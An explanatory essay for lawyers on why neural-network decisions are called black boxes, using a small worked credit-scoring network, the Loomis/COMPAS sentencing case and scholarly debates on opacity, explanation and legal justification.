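# Neural networks as black boxes: explaining AI decisions to lawyers, and what participation in design can change

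## How a neural network learns to decide from data

A neural network is a computer program that turns input numbers into an output through layers of weighted sums. The weights are numbers set by an automatic procedure called training, not by a person. Training adjusts them until the program's outputs fit a large collection of past cases. Neural networks recognise faces, translate text, flag suspicious card payments and estimate whether a borrower will repay. When a company or a public office acts on such an estimate, the result may be an automated decision, which is a decision about a person that a computer system makes or that rests mainly on its output.

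Someone turned down by a bank would normally want to know which rule the bank applied, so that their lawyer can argue that the rule is unlawful or does not fit the facts. A neural network applies a rule of a sort, but nobody wrote it, and it exists only as a long table of numbers. This is why people complain that such systems are black boxes. The mechanics are simple enough to follow by hand on a small example.

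### Written rules and learned rules

A bank that wants a computer to handle loan applications can have an employee write the rule "refuse if debts exceed income" and a programmer put it into code. This is a rule-based system, and a refused applicant can check the rule against her payslip and her debts. Alternatively, the bank can collect the files of past borrowers, note who repaid, and run a program that searches for the combination of facts that best separates those who repaid from those who didn't. This is data-driven design. The system learns its rule from examples instead of having a person write it, but people still choose the goal, the data, the inputs, the training method and the cut-off.

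Some systems learn to copy human judgement. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of essay-marking software, which is trained on essays that teachers have graded and learns to give similar grades. It may do so by rewarding sophisticated vocabulary, which good essays tend to contain, without checking whether the argument holds together. Other systems, usually including those used for credit scoring, learn to predict an outcome such as default on a loan, and need no earlier human decisions to imitate.

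The EU's AI Act makes a related distinction. It excludes software that runs on rules "defined solely by natural persons", and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat the capacity to derive a model from data as one characteristic of the systems the Act covers. But the Act also covers some systems that reason from knowledge encoded by human experts.

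Written rules also go wrong when programmers misread policies, software has bugs, or forms have no place to record an important fact. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes an assessor for a state care programme who recorded no foot problems for a person because that person was an amputee. In Britain, courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud based on evidence from faulty software. Reviewers can still look for errors in a rule-based system by comparing its code with the written policy, but a learned rule has no such policy to check against.

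### A credit network small enough to check

Suppose the bank feeds three facts about each applicant into a network: yearly income *a* and total debt *b*, both in units of 10,000 euros, and *c*, the number of years at the current address. These are the inputs. Between the inputs and the output lies a hidden layer, here of two units. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the result if it is positive and zero if it is not. After training, the two units compute

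h1 = max(0, a − b − 1)

h2 = max(0, 2 − c)

and the output, the score, is h1 − h2. The bank grants credit when the score is 1 or more. That cut-off is the decision threshold. Apart from the threshold, the whole network consists of ten numbers:

| Unit | Weight on income | Weight on debt | Weight on years at address | Constant | Weight of the unit in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
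| h2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 |

An applicant earns 30,000 euros, owes 15,000 and has lived at her address for one year, so a = 3, b = 1.5 and c = 1. The unit h1 gives 3 − 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The unit h2 gives 2 − 1 = 1. Her score is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, well below 1, so the bank refuses her. She would have easily passed the written rule, since her debts are only half her income.

A network this small is easy to describe in words. Income helps an applicant only to the extent that it exceeds her debts by more than 10,000 euros. Having lived at her address for less than two years counts against her, but time beyond two years makes no difference, because each unit outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative. Without this cutoff, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

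Real lenders often score credit with models other than neural networks. In *AI's impact on banking*, an article in the European Central Bank (ECB) supervision newsletter, Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report that the 13 banks they studied mainly used models built from decision trees for credit scoring, and neural networks mainly for detecting fraud. They warn against generalising from so few banks. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, and a single tree is easy to read. But some tree-based methods combine the answers of a large number of trees, so neural networks are not the only models that are hard to follow.

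### How training finds the weights

At the start of training the weights are arbitrary, usually random. The program runs past cases through the network and compares the scores with what happened. In *Playing with the Data*, a guide to machine learning for legal scholars, Lehr and Ohm (2017) explain that all such methods work by optimising an objective function. This is a formula for the goal, and it often measures how wrong the outputs are. The bank might set a target score of 1 for each past borrower who repaid and 0 for each who defaulted, then calculate the error as the square of the difference between score and target.

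Late in training, for example, nine of the ten numbers may have reached their final values, while the weight of h2 in the score is still −0.9 instead of −1. Among the past cases is a borrower with an income of 40,000 euros, debts of 10,000 and one year at the address, who defaulted. For this borrower h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, so the score is 1.1, the target is 0 and the squared error is 1.21. Another borrower, with an income of 35,000 euros and otherwise the same figures, repaid. The score is 0.6, the target is 1 and the squared error is 0.16. Changing the weight to −1 lowers the scores to 1 and 0.5. The error for the borrower who defaulted falls to 1 and the error for the one who repaid rises to 0.25. The total falls from 1.37 to 1.25, so training makes this change. If these two were the only cases, training would keep lowering the weight to −1.25, but the rest of the data determines where it stops.

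The trained network still gets both borrowers wrong. The one who defaulted scores exactly 1 and would get credit, while the one who repaid scores 0.5 and would not. Training reduced the total error over all the cases without changing either decision, because a lower total doesn't guarantee a correct decision in any one case. The weight for a short stay at an address is −1 because that value fitted the bank's old files, and nobody at the bank had to believe that a short stay is a bad sign.

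A real network has far too many weights to try out one at a time. Backpropagation works backwards from the error, layer by layer, to compute how much a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error. The program then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error and repeats the process, often many thousands of times. This process is called deep learning when the network has several hidden layers. Such networks can also learn which intermediate quantities to compute from raw data, which engineers used to work out by hand.

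Training normally ends before the system goes into use. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), a summary of what the same 13 banks told their supervisors, no bank let its models keep learning after deployment. If the bank keeps the weights and the application, it can rerun the refused applicant's figures in a later review and get −0.5 again.

### Why reading the weights stops helping

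In the small network, h1 looks like a measure of spare income, but that label comes from the reader, not from training. The reader can supply it only because h1 happens to match an idea that people already have.

Even here, a single weight means little by itself, because only the weights in combination determine what happens to an applicant. If we multiply everything that goes into h1 by ten, so that the unit computes max(0, 10a − 10b − 10), and cut its weight in the score from 1 to 0.1, every applicant keeps the same score. For the refused applicant, h1 is now 5 and contributes 0.5, as before. Yet the weight on income has gone from 1 to 10. Swapping the two units also leaves every score unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general proof of both facts for a hidden layer of any width. The survey *Symmetry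 in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes further cases, such as a unit whose input weights are all zero, which outputs zero whether its constant is 0 or −1.

A patient reader can work through the combinations of ten numbers, but not those in a large network. A network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and one output has 1,103,001 weights and constants. Reading one per second, day and night, would take almost 13 days, and reading a billion would take about 32 years. Someone who had read them all would still not know why the bank turned down a particular applicant.

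A weight can also affect one applicant's score and not another's. For anyone who has lived at an address for two years or more, h2 is zero, so its weight does not affect the score. In a network with 2,000 hidden units, each applicant activates a different set of units, and those in the second layer respond to mixtures of those in the first. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which reports an attempt to train more legible networks, says that in ordinary ones each unit connects to thousands of others and most units seem to perform many distinct functions. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), which presents the same work, describes these ordinary networks as a web that "no human can easily decipher".

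Writing for legal readers, Loredan concludes in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design* that decisions from deep learning are by default "opaque, unintelligible, and untraceable", because training makes many small adjustments and the network spreads meaning across its layers. "Untraceable" is too strong, since the bank can print out every multiplication behind a refusal and an expert can confirm that the arithmetic is right. But the printout may contain nothing a person would recognise as a reason.

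### What people choose and what training sets

Training supplied the ten numbers in the table. People settled the rest, including the number of layers and units. Lehr and Ohm count eight steps from defining the problem to running the finished model, and complain that legal scholars attend to the data and the running model and skip most of what lies between. The human choices that bear most directly on a decision about a person are these:

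1. What to predict. A bank wants reliable customers, but no file has a column for reliability, so somebody has to pick a thing that can be counted: one missed payment, say, or a loss within two years. A health-care case in *When is automated decision making legitimate?* shows how much hangs on this. Developers built a program to find patients who would benefit from extra care, and had it predict their costs. It underrated the needs of Black patients, who cost less than other patients in equally poor health. The chapter adds an uncomfortable possibility: perhaps saving money was what the health system wanted, and then the target was no slip.

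2. Which past cases. The bank knows who repaid only among the people it lent to. Lehr and Ohm infer that a credit model will probably predict less well for applicants who resemble those the bank used to reject. Cleaning the data involves judgement too. Deleting 100 incomplete files out of a million is harmless, unless they belong to a group with only 1,000 people in it.

3. Which inputs. Someone put years at the address on the list and left out, for instance, a record of rent paid on time. Leaving out a sensitive attribute such as ethnicity does not keep it from having an effect, because the network can pick it up through other inputs that go along with it, as NACDL (2021), the American association of criminal defence lawyers, warns in its training slides.

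4. Which measure of error. The squared error used above treats a loan to a future defaulter and the refusal of a good payer alike. Lehr and Ohm think it very rare for the people concerned to see two kinds of mistake as equally bad. They cite a project on domestic violence in which those consulted rated a failure to foresee violence as ten times as costly as a false alarm. Developers can build such a ratio into training, and the weights then come out differently.

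5. Which threshold. At 0.5 instead of 1, the borrower who repaid in the training example would have got the loan, though the refused applicant still would not. More future defaulters would get loans as well. NACDL calls thresholds policy decisions that trade one type of error against another and make the technology no smarter.

6. Which tests. Developers hold back part of the data, commonly 20 to 30 per cent, and check the trained model against it. The held-back cases come from the same pool as the others. If the pool contains nobody of the kind the bank used to reject, a good test result is worth little for them.

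People who draft a rule by hand argue over how much each criterion should count, while people who build a predictor leave that weighing to training and argue, if they argue at all, over the target. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* identifies an advantage in this. Housing authorities that wrote their own priority rules put veterans ahead of households with severe rent burdens and rarely made their reasons explicit, whereas a target for prediction has to be stated before training can begin. The drawback, the chapter adds, is that need, merit and other considerations that a committee could weigh separately now have to fit into one number. Nobody making these choices had the refused applicant in mind, and it is disputed whether a record of them could explain her refusal.

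### Deciding and advising

The effect of a score of −0.5 on the applicant depends on how the bank uses it. The bank's software may send a refusal immediately, without human review, or a loan officer may see the score, read the file and decide for herself. The European Commission calls an output that people will evaluate a recommendation, and adds that recommendations become decisions if a system applies them automatically.

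Ten of the 13 banks in the ECB's workshops used AI for credit scoring. They said the models mostly supported human decision-makers, except with small retail loans, which the banks often automated. But the banks did not agree on what a "human in the loop" was. In some cases the human only explained the decision afterwards to customers who asked. An officer with authority to overrule the network could hear that an applicant moved house a year ago to take a better job, a fact the network has no input for, and lend her the money anyway.

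## What critics mean by a black box

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see, but whose process for turning one into the other is hidden from them or beyond their understanding. A borrower who calls the network that refused her loan a black box could mean several things. The bank may refuse to show her the network, or it may have shown her a table of weights that she can't read. She may have hired an engineer who can read weights but gave up because there were a million of them. Or the engineer may have followed every step and found that the bank marks people down for having moved house recently, which the borrower thinks is absurd. A court could address the first complaint by ordering the bank to hand over its weights, but disclosure would not make the rule about moving house any more sensible.

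### Secrecy, skill and complexity

Pasquale, in *The Black Box Society* (2015), notes that "black box" can also mean a recording device, like those in aeroplanes. He thinks people now live with both kinds of box. Firms and governments track people ever more closely, and the people tracked have little idea where the information goes or what anyone does with it. He mainly objects to secrecy as a form of power. Companies seek out intimate details about customers and employees while telling regulators as little as they can about their own methods.

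Secrecy does not account for all of his cases. Alan Rubel's review of *The Black Box Society* describes financial securities so complex that no single analyst could understand them or the models behind them, yet their users trusted the models anyway. Publishing those models would not have helped much.

In a 2016 article, the researcher Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity, which Danaher (2016) explains in *What's happening inside the black box*. The first is deliberate concealment. Google hides how it ranks web pages, partly to keep competitors from copying its methods and website owners from gaming the results, and a tax office has similar reasons to hide how it identifies likely fraudsters. The second is lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read program code even when it is public. The third is a mismatch between human reasoning and computation that runs over thousands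 of properties of the data at once, which would remain even if nothing were hidden and everyone could program.

Danaher also includes under the mismatch software that large teams have patched together over the years from older code. Chesterman (2020), in *Through A Glass, Darkly*, calls such systems complex but explainable in principle, and reserves the term "naturally opaque" for some kinds of deep learning. His division seems better for a lawyer. Engineers with enough time can untangle patched code because someone wrote each piece for a purpose, but nobody chose the weights of a trained network for a purpose that an engineer could recover.

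*On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* criticizes Burrell for never defining opacity itself, and notes that the causes of opacity may vary with the person and the context. For example, whether the bank's ten-number network is opaque to someone depends on whether they remember school algebra.

### A rule that people can follow but not make sense of

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) build on Burrell's list but change its emphasis. They argue that secrecy and the need for expertise are old problems that have little to do with machine learning, because people were hiding the reasons for their decisions long before computers. They think two other properties set learned models apart.

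These critics call a model inscrutable when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that nobody can practically inspect them. Their test is whether a person could work out in their head what the model would do with a given input. This is easier if the model is linear, monotonic and continuous, and has few inputs. A model is linear if each extra unit of an input changes the output by the same amount, monotonic if raising an input always pushes the output in the same direction, and continuous if a small change in an input never makes the output jump. Having few inputs helps because people cannot picture a graph of more than three variables. The bank's small network is not linear, since time at an address stops counting after two years. But it has only three inputs, its score never jumps, and a longer stay never lowers the score, so a patient reader can predict what the network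 will do.

A model is nonintuitive, in their terms, when people can see which statistical relationship it uses but cannot sensibly explain why that relationship exists. They borrow an example from the law professor Paul Ohm, who imagines marketers using the fruit people eat at breakfast to choose which shoes to advertise to them.

Selbst and Barocas describe a real credit-scoring system, taken from a 1980 law review article, that is closer to the refused borrower's case. It gave applicants 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 if they had lived there for between six months and nearly a year and a half, and 27 from then until almost three and a half years. They could not get back to 39 until they had stayed for seven and a half years. Selbst and Barocas use the system to show how complex scoring can be, but anyone can look up this part of it in seconds.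 It is harder to explain why somebody who moved in last week should score higher than somebody who moved in three years ago. The points alone don't show whether recent movers really repaid more often or the lender had so few of them on file that the figure was a fluke.

Selbst and Barocas argue that the causes of human behaviour can be just as complicated and surprising as any correlation, so restricting models to causes would not necessarily make their rules simpler or less surprising. To judge a strange rule, they would look at how the developers arrived at it.

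### Opacity, strangeness, unpredictability and justification

Brożek, Furman and colleagues (2023) are more sceptical. In *The black box problem revisited*, published in *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, they argue that the black box problem is four overlapping problems: opacity, strangeness, unpredictability and justification. They regard strangeness and unpredictability as real difficulties and dismiss the other two.

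One reply to the opacity objection starts with an imaginary program that recommends sentences for repeat offenders. Its designers know how it searches past cases for patterns, but not which pattern led to a particular recommendation. Nobody knows which pattern led to a judge's decision either. Psychological research suggests that people make most decisions unconsciously, and researchers are still trying to find out how the mind detects patterns, whereas engineers know how their programs do it. The mind is therefore more opaque than the program, and since nobody rejects judges for being opaque, opacity cannot be the real objection to software.

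The argument compares knowledge of how a program learns with knowledge of how a mind works, but a defendant wants to know about one decision. Brożek and colleagues suggest that their program might have found that highly intelligent offenders without a steady job reoffend more often and need longer sentences. A defence lawyer would want to know that, to argue that intelligence is no ground for a longer sentence. A description of the training procedure would be the same for every defendant, so it would not reveal this pattern. Brożek and colleagues concede that people with a legal or economic interest in a decision should get an understandable account of how the algorithm functions. Such an account would help people who lack technical skill, but it need not identify the pattern.

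The authors argue that AI bothers people because it is strange, not because it is opaque. People explain one another's behaviour through beliefs, desires and intentions, so automatically that a judge's mind seems transparent to them when it isn't. Software doesn't fit this scheme, and the authors doubt that people will ever see it as a genuine decision-maker. They conclude that explanations should be judged more by psychological criteria, such as understanding and trust, than by technical ones. This standard is risky in court, since a false explanation can also inspire trust.

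Unpredictability is the discomfort people feel at unexpected results. The authors say nobody would question a needlessly elaborate learning program that added two numbers under 100 and had been right several million times, because its answers are the expected ones. Yet people build learning systems to find what they would not have expected. The tension is real, but the example leaves out the difficulty of checking a prediction. Anyone can check a sum with a pencil, but a court cannot check on the day of sentencing whether a defendant will offend again, so it has nothing to compare a surprising prediction with.

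On justification, the authors again draw on psychology. Research suggests that people often decide first and find reasons afterwards, although lawyers like to think that the reasoning comes first. If the research is right, what should count is whether someone can defend the decision afterwards. The authors sketch a system in which an "intuitive" module learns from past cases and proposes a decision, and a "rational" module works backwards from the proposal to look for a legal justification. If it finds none, the system rejects or modifies the proposal and tries again.

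Because the program can reject a decision as well as justify it, it would catch decisions that no rule allows. It would do less where the law permits a wide range of outcomes. If a judge may lawfully impose anything from probation to ten years, the program could probably justify a sentence of six years or of four. Sometimes the law also restricts the reasons for a decision. In American employment cases, as Selbst and Barocas explain, an employer can answer a claim of discrimination with a lawful reason for its decision, and the employee can then try to prove that the reason is a pretext. A justification composed afterwards would be useless there if it did not match the real reason. The argument for such justifications therefore holds where only the permissibility of the result matters, but not where the law forbids certain reasons.

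### COMPAS and a secret method

In February 2013, as Chesterman recounts, someone fired a sawn-off shotgun at a house in La Crosse, Wisconsin. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The background report for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe. COMPAS rates defendants from one to ten on their risk of misconduct before trial, of reoffending in general and of violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and gave him six years in prison and five years of supervision after release.

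On appeal, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let his sentence stand in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret and did not disclose how it weighed the facts about a defendant. Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of a calculation he was not allowed to see, that scores drawn from group data denied him an individual sentence, and that COMPAS improperly considered gender. The court answered that he could check the inputs, because the report listed 21 questions with his answers, and that he could dispute the scores with other evidence. It accepted the use of gender as a way to make predictions more accurate.

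The court did restrict what judges may do with the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and the scores may not settle whether an offender can live safely in the community. Judges must also name other factors that independently support the sentence. Any background report with COMPAS scores has to carry these limits and five warnings:

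- The company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores come from group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates a disproportionate share of minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a study to validate it for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
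- Northpointe developed COMPAS to help corrections staff with treatment, supervision and parole, and did not design it for sentencing.

Secrecy kept Loomis from examining COMPAS, which was not a deep network. He could confirm that he had twelve earlier arrests on file but could not find out how much they affected his risk score. He and the state also disagreed about how the program used gender. Loomis said it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men.

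Lack of skill added to the opacity. In a separate opinion, Justice Abrahamson wrote that the judges had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief, over her objection. She also cited a study in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did, so the secret method may not have been very complex.

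Outsiders could test the scores without knowing the formula. The news organisation ProPublica analysed the records of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and reported that COMPAS was far more likely to overrate the risk of black defendants than of white ones. Northpointe disputed this. A California study from 2010 found that the scale for general reoffending met the usual standard of accuracy but the scale for violence did not. These findings are relevant to whether a court should use COMPAS at all, but they cannot show whether Loomis's own scores were wrong.

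An unsigned comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *State v. Loomis* (2017), doubts that the warnings will do much. They mention criticism of COMPAS but not how strong it is, so a judge cannot tell how far to discount a score. The comment also raises the problem of anchoring. People tend to fix on an available figure, however weak, so a judge may lengthen a sentence without noticing the score's influence.

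Disclosing the formula would have answered Loomis's complaint about secrecy, but not his objection to the use of group data. According to Wisconsin's corrections department, a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a record of failed supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence. Such an offender could read the whole formula and still object that he was being judged by what other people did.

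### Published weights that nobody can follow

Suppose the bank replaces its small network with the one of 1,103,001 weights and constants described earlier, and publishes every number. There is no trade secret left, and any engineer can read the code. Selbst and Barocas describe this situation when they write that models open to direct inspection "may defy understanding". Somebody at Northpointe presumably knew how COMPAS produced its scores, but the bank's own engineers understand this network's decisions no better than the borrower's expert does.

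Publication still lets her expert run the network, change one of her inputs and see what happens. In the small network, two years at her address instead of one would raise her score from −0.5 to 0.5, which is still a refusal. The same experiment works on the large network, even if nobody understands it. But the large network has 100 inputs, and even if each could take only two values, there would be more than 10^30 combinations to try, so experiments can reveal an improper influence but cannot show that there are none.

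Whether that matters depends on whether there are other grounds for trusting the decision. Chesterman mentions AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with strategies its programmers could not explain. One of its moves looked like nothing a human would play, and people saw only later that it had prepared the win. The result of the game was enough to vindicate the move. Doctors, he says, also accept treatments based on clinical trials when nobody is sure how they work. He thinks legal decisions are different because they require an assessment of the individual case, and because the legitimacy of some outcomes depends on the process. If a borrower asks about her own case, a bank does not answer her by showing that its network predicts defaults well for applicants as a group.

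### Whether a judge is a black box too

Loomis's case lends some support to Brożek and colleagues. At sentencing, the trial judge cited the risk assessment as one of his grounds for refusing probation, but at a later hearing he said that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without it. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted this after-the-fact justification. Yet nobody, including the judge, could test it, because he could not make the decision again without having seen the score. An engineer can change an input to a neural network and see how the output changes, so in this respect the human mind is harder to inspect.

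The comparison leaves out the many safeguards that courts have built around judges because nobody can see into their heads. In Wisconsin, a judge commits a legal error by imposing a sentence without explaining the reasoning, or by relying on clearly irrelevant or improper factors. People in the courtroom can also challenge the judge. Loomis's lawyer objected when the judge treated the shooting charges as true for sentencing, and the judge later explained that he had found Loomis's account inconsistent with the facts. Chesterman adds that appeal courts look for errors in a judge's reasons, and that giving no reasons can itself be a ground of appeal. Deeks (2019) lists the duty to give reasons and the worry about reversal among sentencing judges' incentives to demand explanations of the algorithms they use.

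A judge's stated reasons can be challenged and applied to later cases even if they don't accurately record what she was thinking. If a judge says she imposed a long sentence because of an earlier conviction, and there was no such conviction, the defendant can show this and the sentence may be overturned. A second judge who cites the same reason has to show that it fits the facts of the new case. Juries are an exception, as Chesterman notes, but they make a limited set of decisions.

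A defender of automated decisions could reply that if a judge's reasons need not be the real causes of a decision, neither must a machine's. This is partly right, but rejecting a reason has different effects in the two cases. A judge who learns on appeal that a factor was unlawful has to decide again without it. If a network refuses a loan and a separate program writes the letter explaining why, removing a bad reason from the letter doesn't change the network, which will refuse the next similar applicant too. The two-module design partly solves this problem because a failed justification blocks the decision, but someone outside the system would still need the power to rule that the justification had failed.

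United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* argues that people can question, appeal and overturn a flawed human judgment, but that such challenges are "largely illusory" when a biased algorithm handles millions of decisions a day. That claim is too sweeping in the case of Loomis, who got two hearings on his motion and a full appeal. But those proceedings were about the judge's use of the scores, and he never got the chance to show that the scores themselves came from a faulty calculation.

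Brożek and colleagues conclude that we should ask for no more explanation from software than from people, at least where the software performs no worse. This would be a demanding standard, since a judge owes the parties reasons, a hearing and a route of appeal. It would also require evidence of how well the software performs, which Wisconsin did not yet have for its own population when Loomis went to prison.

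### Matching the remedy to the obstacle

| Obstacle | Remedy that fits | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate secrecy | A court order to disclose, or inspection by an independent auditor | Readers may lack the skill to use what they receive |
| Lack of technical skill | Expert witnesses, specialist journalists, better public education | Experts may find the model too complex as well |
| A model too complex to follow | A simpler model, new forms of explanation, or a human decision | The rule may turn out to be clear but strange |
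| A rule that makes no intuitive sense | Records of how and why the developers arrived at it | The law may still forbid the rule |
| A human decision-maker's private thinking | Published reasons, questioning and appeal | The real motive may stay unknown |

Secrecy has to be removed first, because outsiders cannot tell whether a hidden method is also too complex until someone has inspected it. Danaher considers secrecy the easiest obstacle to remove in principle, since people created it and can undo it, although powerful interests oppose this. Where full publication would let applicants game the system, he suggests having auditors inspect the method on the public's behalf, much as regulators examine medicines. Local law determines how far a company can resist disclosure by claiming trade secrets, and European rules differ from Wisconsin's.

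The Supreme Court of Wisconsin left the method secret, without requiring an auditor to examine it, and told judges to be careful. This asks judges to correct for a flaw whose size they cannot estimate. The *State v. Loomis* comment favored excluding tools with secret methods, or restricting their use until more studies were available. Justice Abrahamson pointed out that Northpointe's brief might have helped the justices understand the tool, and that they could have allowed for the company's financial interest when reading it.

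Danaher thinks that when a model is too complex even for experts to understand, the only solution is to redesign the system so that it no longer depends on such a model. This is hard once the system is in use, as he admits, so a bank or a court has the most choice before it buys one.

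## What a lawyer needs from an explanation

Suppose the refused applicant hires a lawyer, who asks the bank why it turned her client down. An engineer reruns the figures and replies that the score was −0.5, that the bank lends at 1 or more, and that having only one year at the current address lowered the score by one point. The reply is accurate, but the lawyer still doesn't know whether the refusal was lawful.

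The engineer has given a causal explanation of what made the system produce this output. The lawyer needs a legal justification, meaning reasons showing that the applicable rules and facts permit or require the decision. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* and apply it to university admissions in France. For them, an explanation describes how a decision came about, while a justification gives reasons meant to make it acceptable to the person it affects. Acceptability is different from lawfulness, since an applicant may resent a refusal that the law plainly allows or accept one that it forbids.

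### A true cause and an open legal question

The statement "the address term lowered the score" is true, but it only partly explains the refusal. The bank would have refused this applicant even without that term, because applicants who have lived at their address for two years or more need an income at least 20,000 euros above their debts, and hers is only 15,000 above.

Even with the full causal explanation, the lawyer still has most of her work to do. She has to check the bank's facts. If her client has really lived at the address for three years, the file is wrong, although correcting it would not get the client the loan. She also has to ask whether the bank may consider the address at all. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) quotes the EU's consumer credit directive, which requires lenders to assess applicants on relevant and accurate information about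 income, expenses and "other financial and economic circumstances". The weight of −1 does not settle whether the address is such a circumstance. The bank will argue that a short stay predicts default, and the lawyer can answer that a useful predictor is not necessarily a financial circumstance.

The rule may also be discriminatory, because people who have recently immigrated cannot have lived at their address for long and so may be affected more than others. To argue this, the lawyer needs figures about other applicants and the bank's reasons for using the criterion, neither of which is in her client's score.

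*The Case Against Explainability* (2023) cites the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's observation that a person who gives a reason for a decision normally appeals to a rule or principle broader than the decision. A bank that tells an applicant "You moved in a year ago" gives a legal reason only if it is prepared to defend the general rule that a short time at an address counts against applicants. Opponents can then check whether the rule is lawful and whether the bank applies it consistently to other people.

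### What Górski means by justifiable AI

Górski, who works on explanation systems at the University of Warsaw, argues that developers mostly use today's technical explanations to find faults and improve their models. If a bank passes this material on to a customer, the result is what he calls a "regulatory fiction", in which the bank may formally comply with the law but the customer learns nothing she can act on.

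Górski's alternative borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science. The context of discovery is how someone arrived at a result, and the context of justification is how they defend it. A chemist may think of a formula in a dream, but colleagues will still judge it by the experiments. Legal realists saw a similar gap between how judges reach decisions and how they justify them. Brożek and colleagues cited that gap to defend opaque software, whereas Górski uses it to demand more from the people who run the software. Nobody expects a judge to provide a record of her neurons firing, he writes, yet technical explanations often provide something similar.

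Justifiable AI, as he describes it, would give the customer the facts of her case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument connecting them, but it could leave out weights and formulas. He compares the bank to a court that hears an expert witness. A Polish court does not have to follow the expert's opinion, and even when it does, its judgment cannot simply state that an expert decided the matter. Similarly, a bank that relies on a score should say why the score should be followed. In the applicant's case, somebody at the bank would have to explain in writing why one year at an address bears on her ability to repay, which may be hard to do, and that difficulty is a reason to require the explanation.

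Górski supports his view with studies of lawyers, some of them his own. In one, software marked the fragments of text that mattered most to its classification. The prospective users, lawyers who work with facts, evidence and chains of argument, were unsure what to make of the marks. In another, tax lawyers found technical explanations completely unlike the material they normally use. He adds that such explanations need instructions, which can introduce bias.

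These findings show that the format is unfamiliar to lawyers, but they can get used to it. Few law students can read a DNA report, and litigators learn to question the people who can. Marked words are also an especially poor substitute for an argument. A statement that the address term lowered the applicant's score by one point is much closer to what a lawyer can use.

### A justification that played no part in the decision

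Suppose the bank adopts Górski's format and writes that it refused the applicant because she works on a fixed-term contract, even though the network has no input for employment. She does work on one, the bank's lending terms mention job security, and it is easy to see how insecure work could lead to missed payments. But if she finds a permanent job at the same pay and reapplies before her second year at the address, she will score −0.5 again unless she has paid off some debt.

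The main objection to justifiable AI is that a justification written after a decision may have nothing to do with why the system made it. Górski wants staff to put what technical methods reveal into a form the customer can use, not to invent reasons. But his standard, a convincing argument from facts and provisions, does not test whether the argument matches the computation. He criticises technical explanations for sometimes misrepresenting the model, and the same criticism applies to justifications. He also thinks language models could write justifications, but concedes that the results might be only "seemingly convincing".

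One of Górski's own examples strengthens the objection. A technical method might attribute 40 per cent of a rejection to the applicant's age of 55. Górski acknowledges that someone who learns that a model discriminates by age can use this in legal proceedings. A bank writing a justification would therefore have a strong incentive to leave age out. A causal explanation is most valuable when the decision-maker would rather not defend the real reason for the decision.

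*The Case Against Explainability* suggests a way to close the gap by treating explanation as part of justification. Under that definition, a bank has to identify the main factors behind the refusal and then show why they justified it. The letter about the fixed-term contract does not meet the first requirement. This standard is better for a lawyer than persuasiveness, but it is harder to meet because someone must first find out what the factors were.

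### What four lawyers would ask for

Counsel for the refused applicant has one client and probably a small budget. She needs to know which facts the bank used, whether they were correct, how each affected the score, and what change would have reversed the decision. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, call this a specific explanation, as opposed to a general one about how a system works. They give two examples from courts. ADELE, a pilot system for judges in Italy and Bulgaria, can predict the outcome of a case but explains its method only in general terms. The Brazilian system INACIA sorts cases by whether they have a basis in law and gives reasons for each classification. Counsel could dispute each of these reasons, but this would achieve little if the reasons did not reflect how the system reached its result.

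The lawyer also has to decide how to contest the decision. If the bank has the wrong address history, she can ask for a correction, but if she objects to the use of addresses at all, she may have to go to a court or a regulator. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that justifications help here because they let people judge both their own outcome and the system as a whole. Many lawyers will also need an expert, since most litigants and their lawyers cannot audit software for bias. Metikoš and van Domselaar cite the "transparency fallacy", the mistaken belief that people can correct a system once they have received information about it.

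American courts can set aside an agency's action as arbitrary, and the agency must show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. Judges reviewing public bodies usually ask a narrow question like this one, rather than whether they would have made the same decision. Deeks considers an agency that regulates a chemical based on a prediction of its health effects. The agency may have to tell the court what kinds of data and model it used, how often the model errs, and possibly how it reached its prediction.

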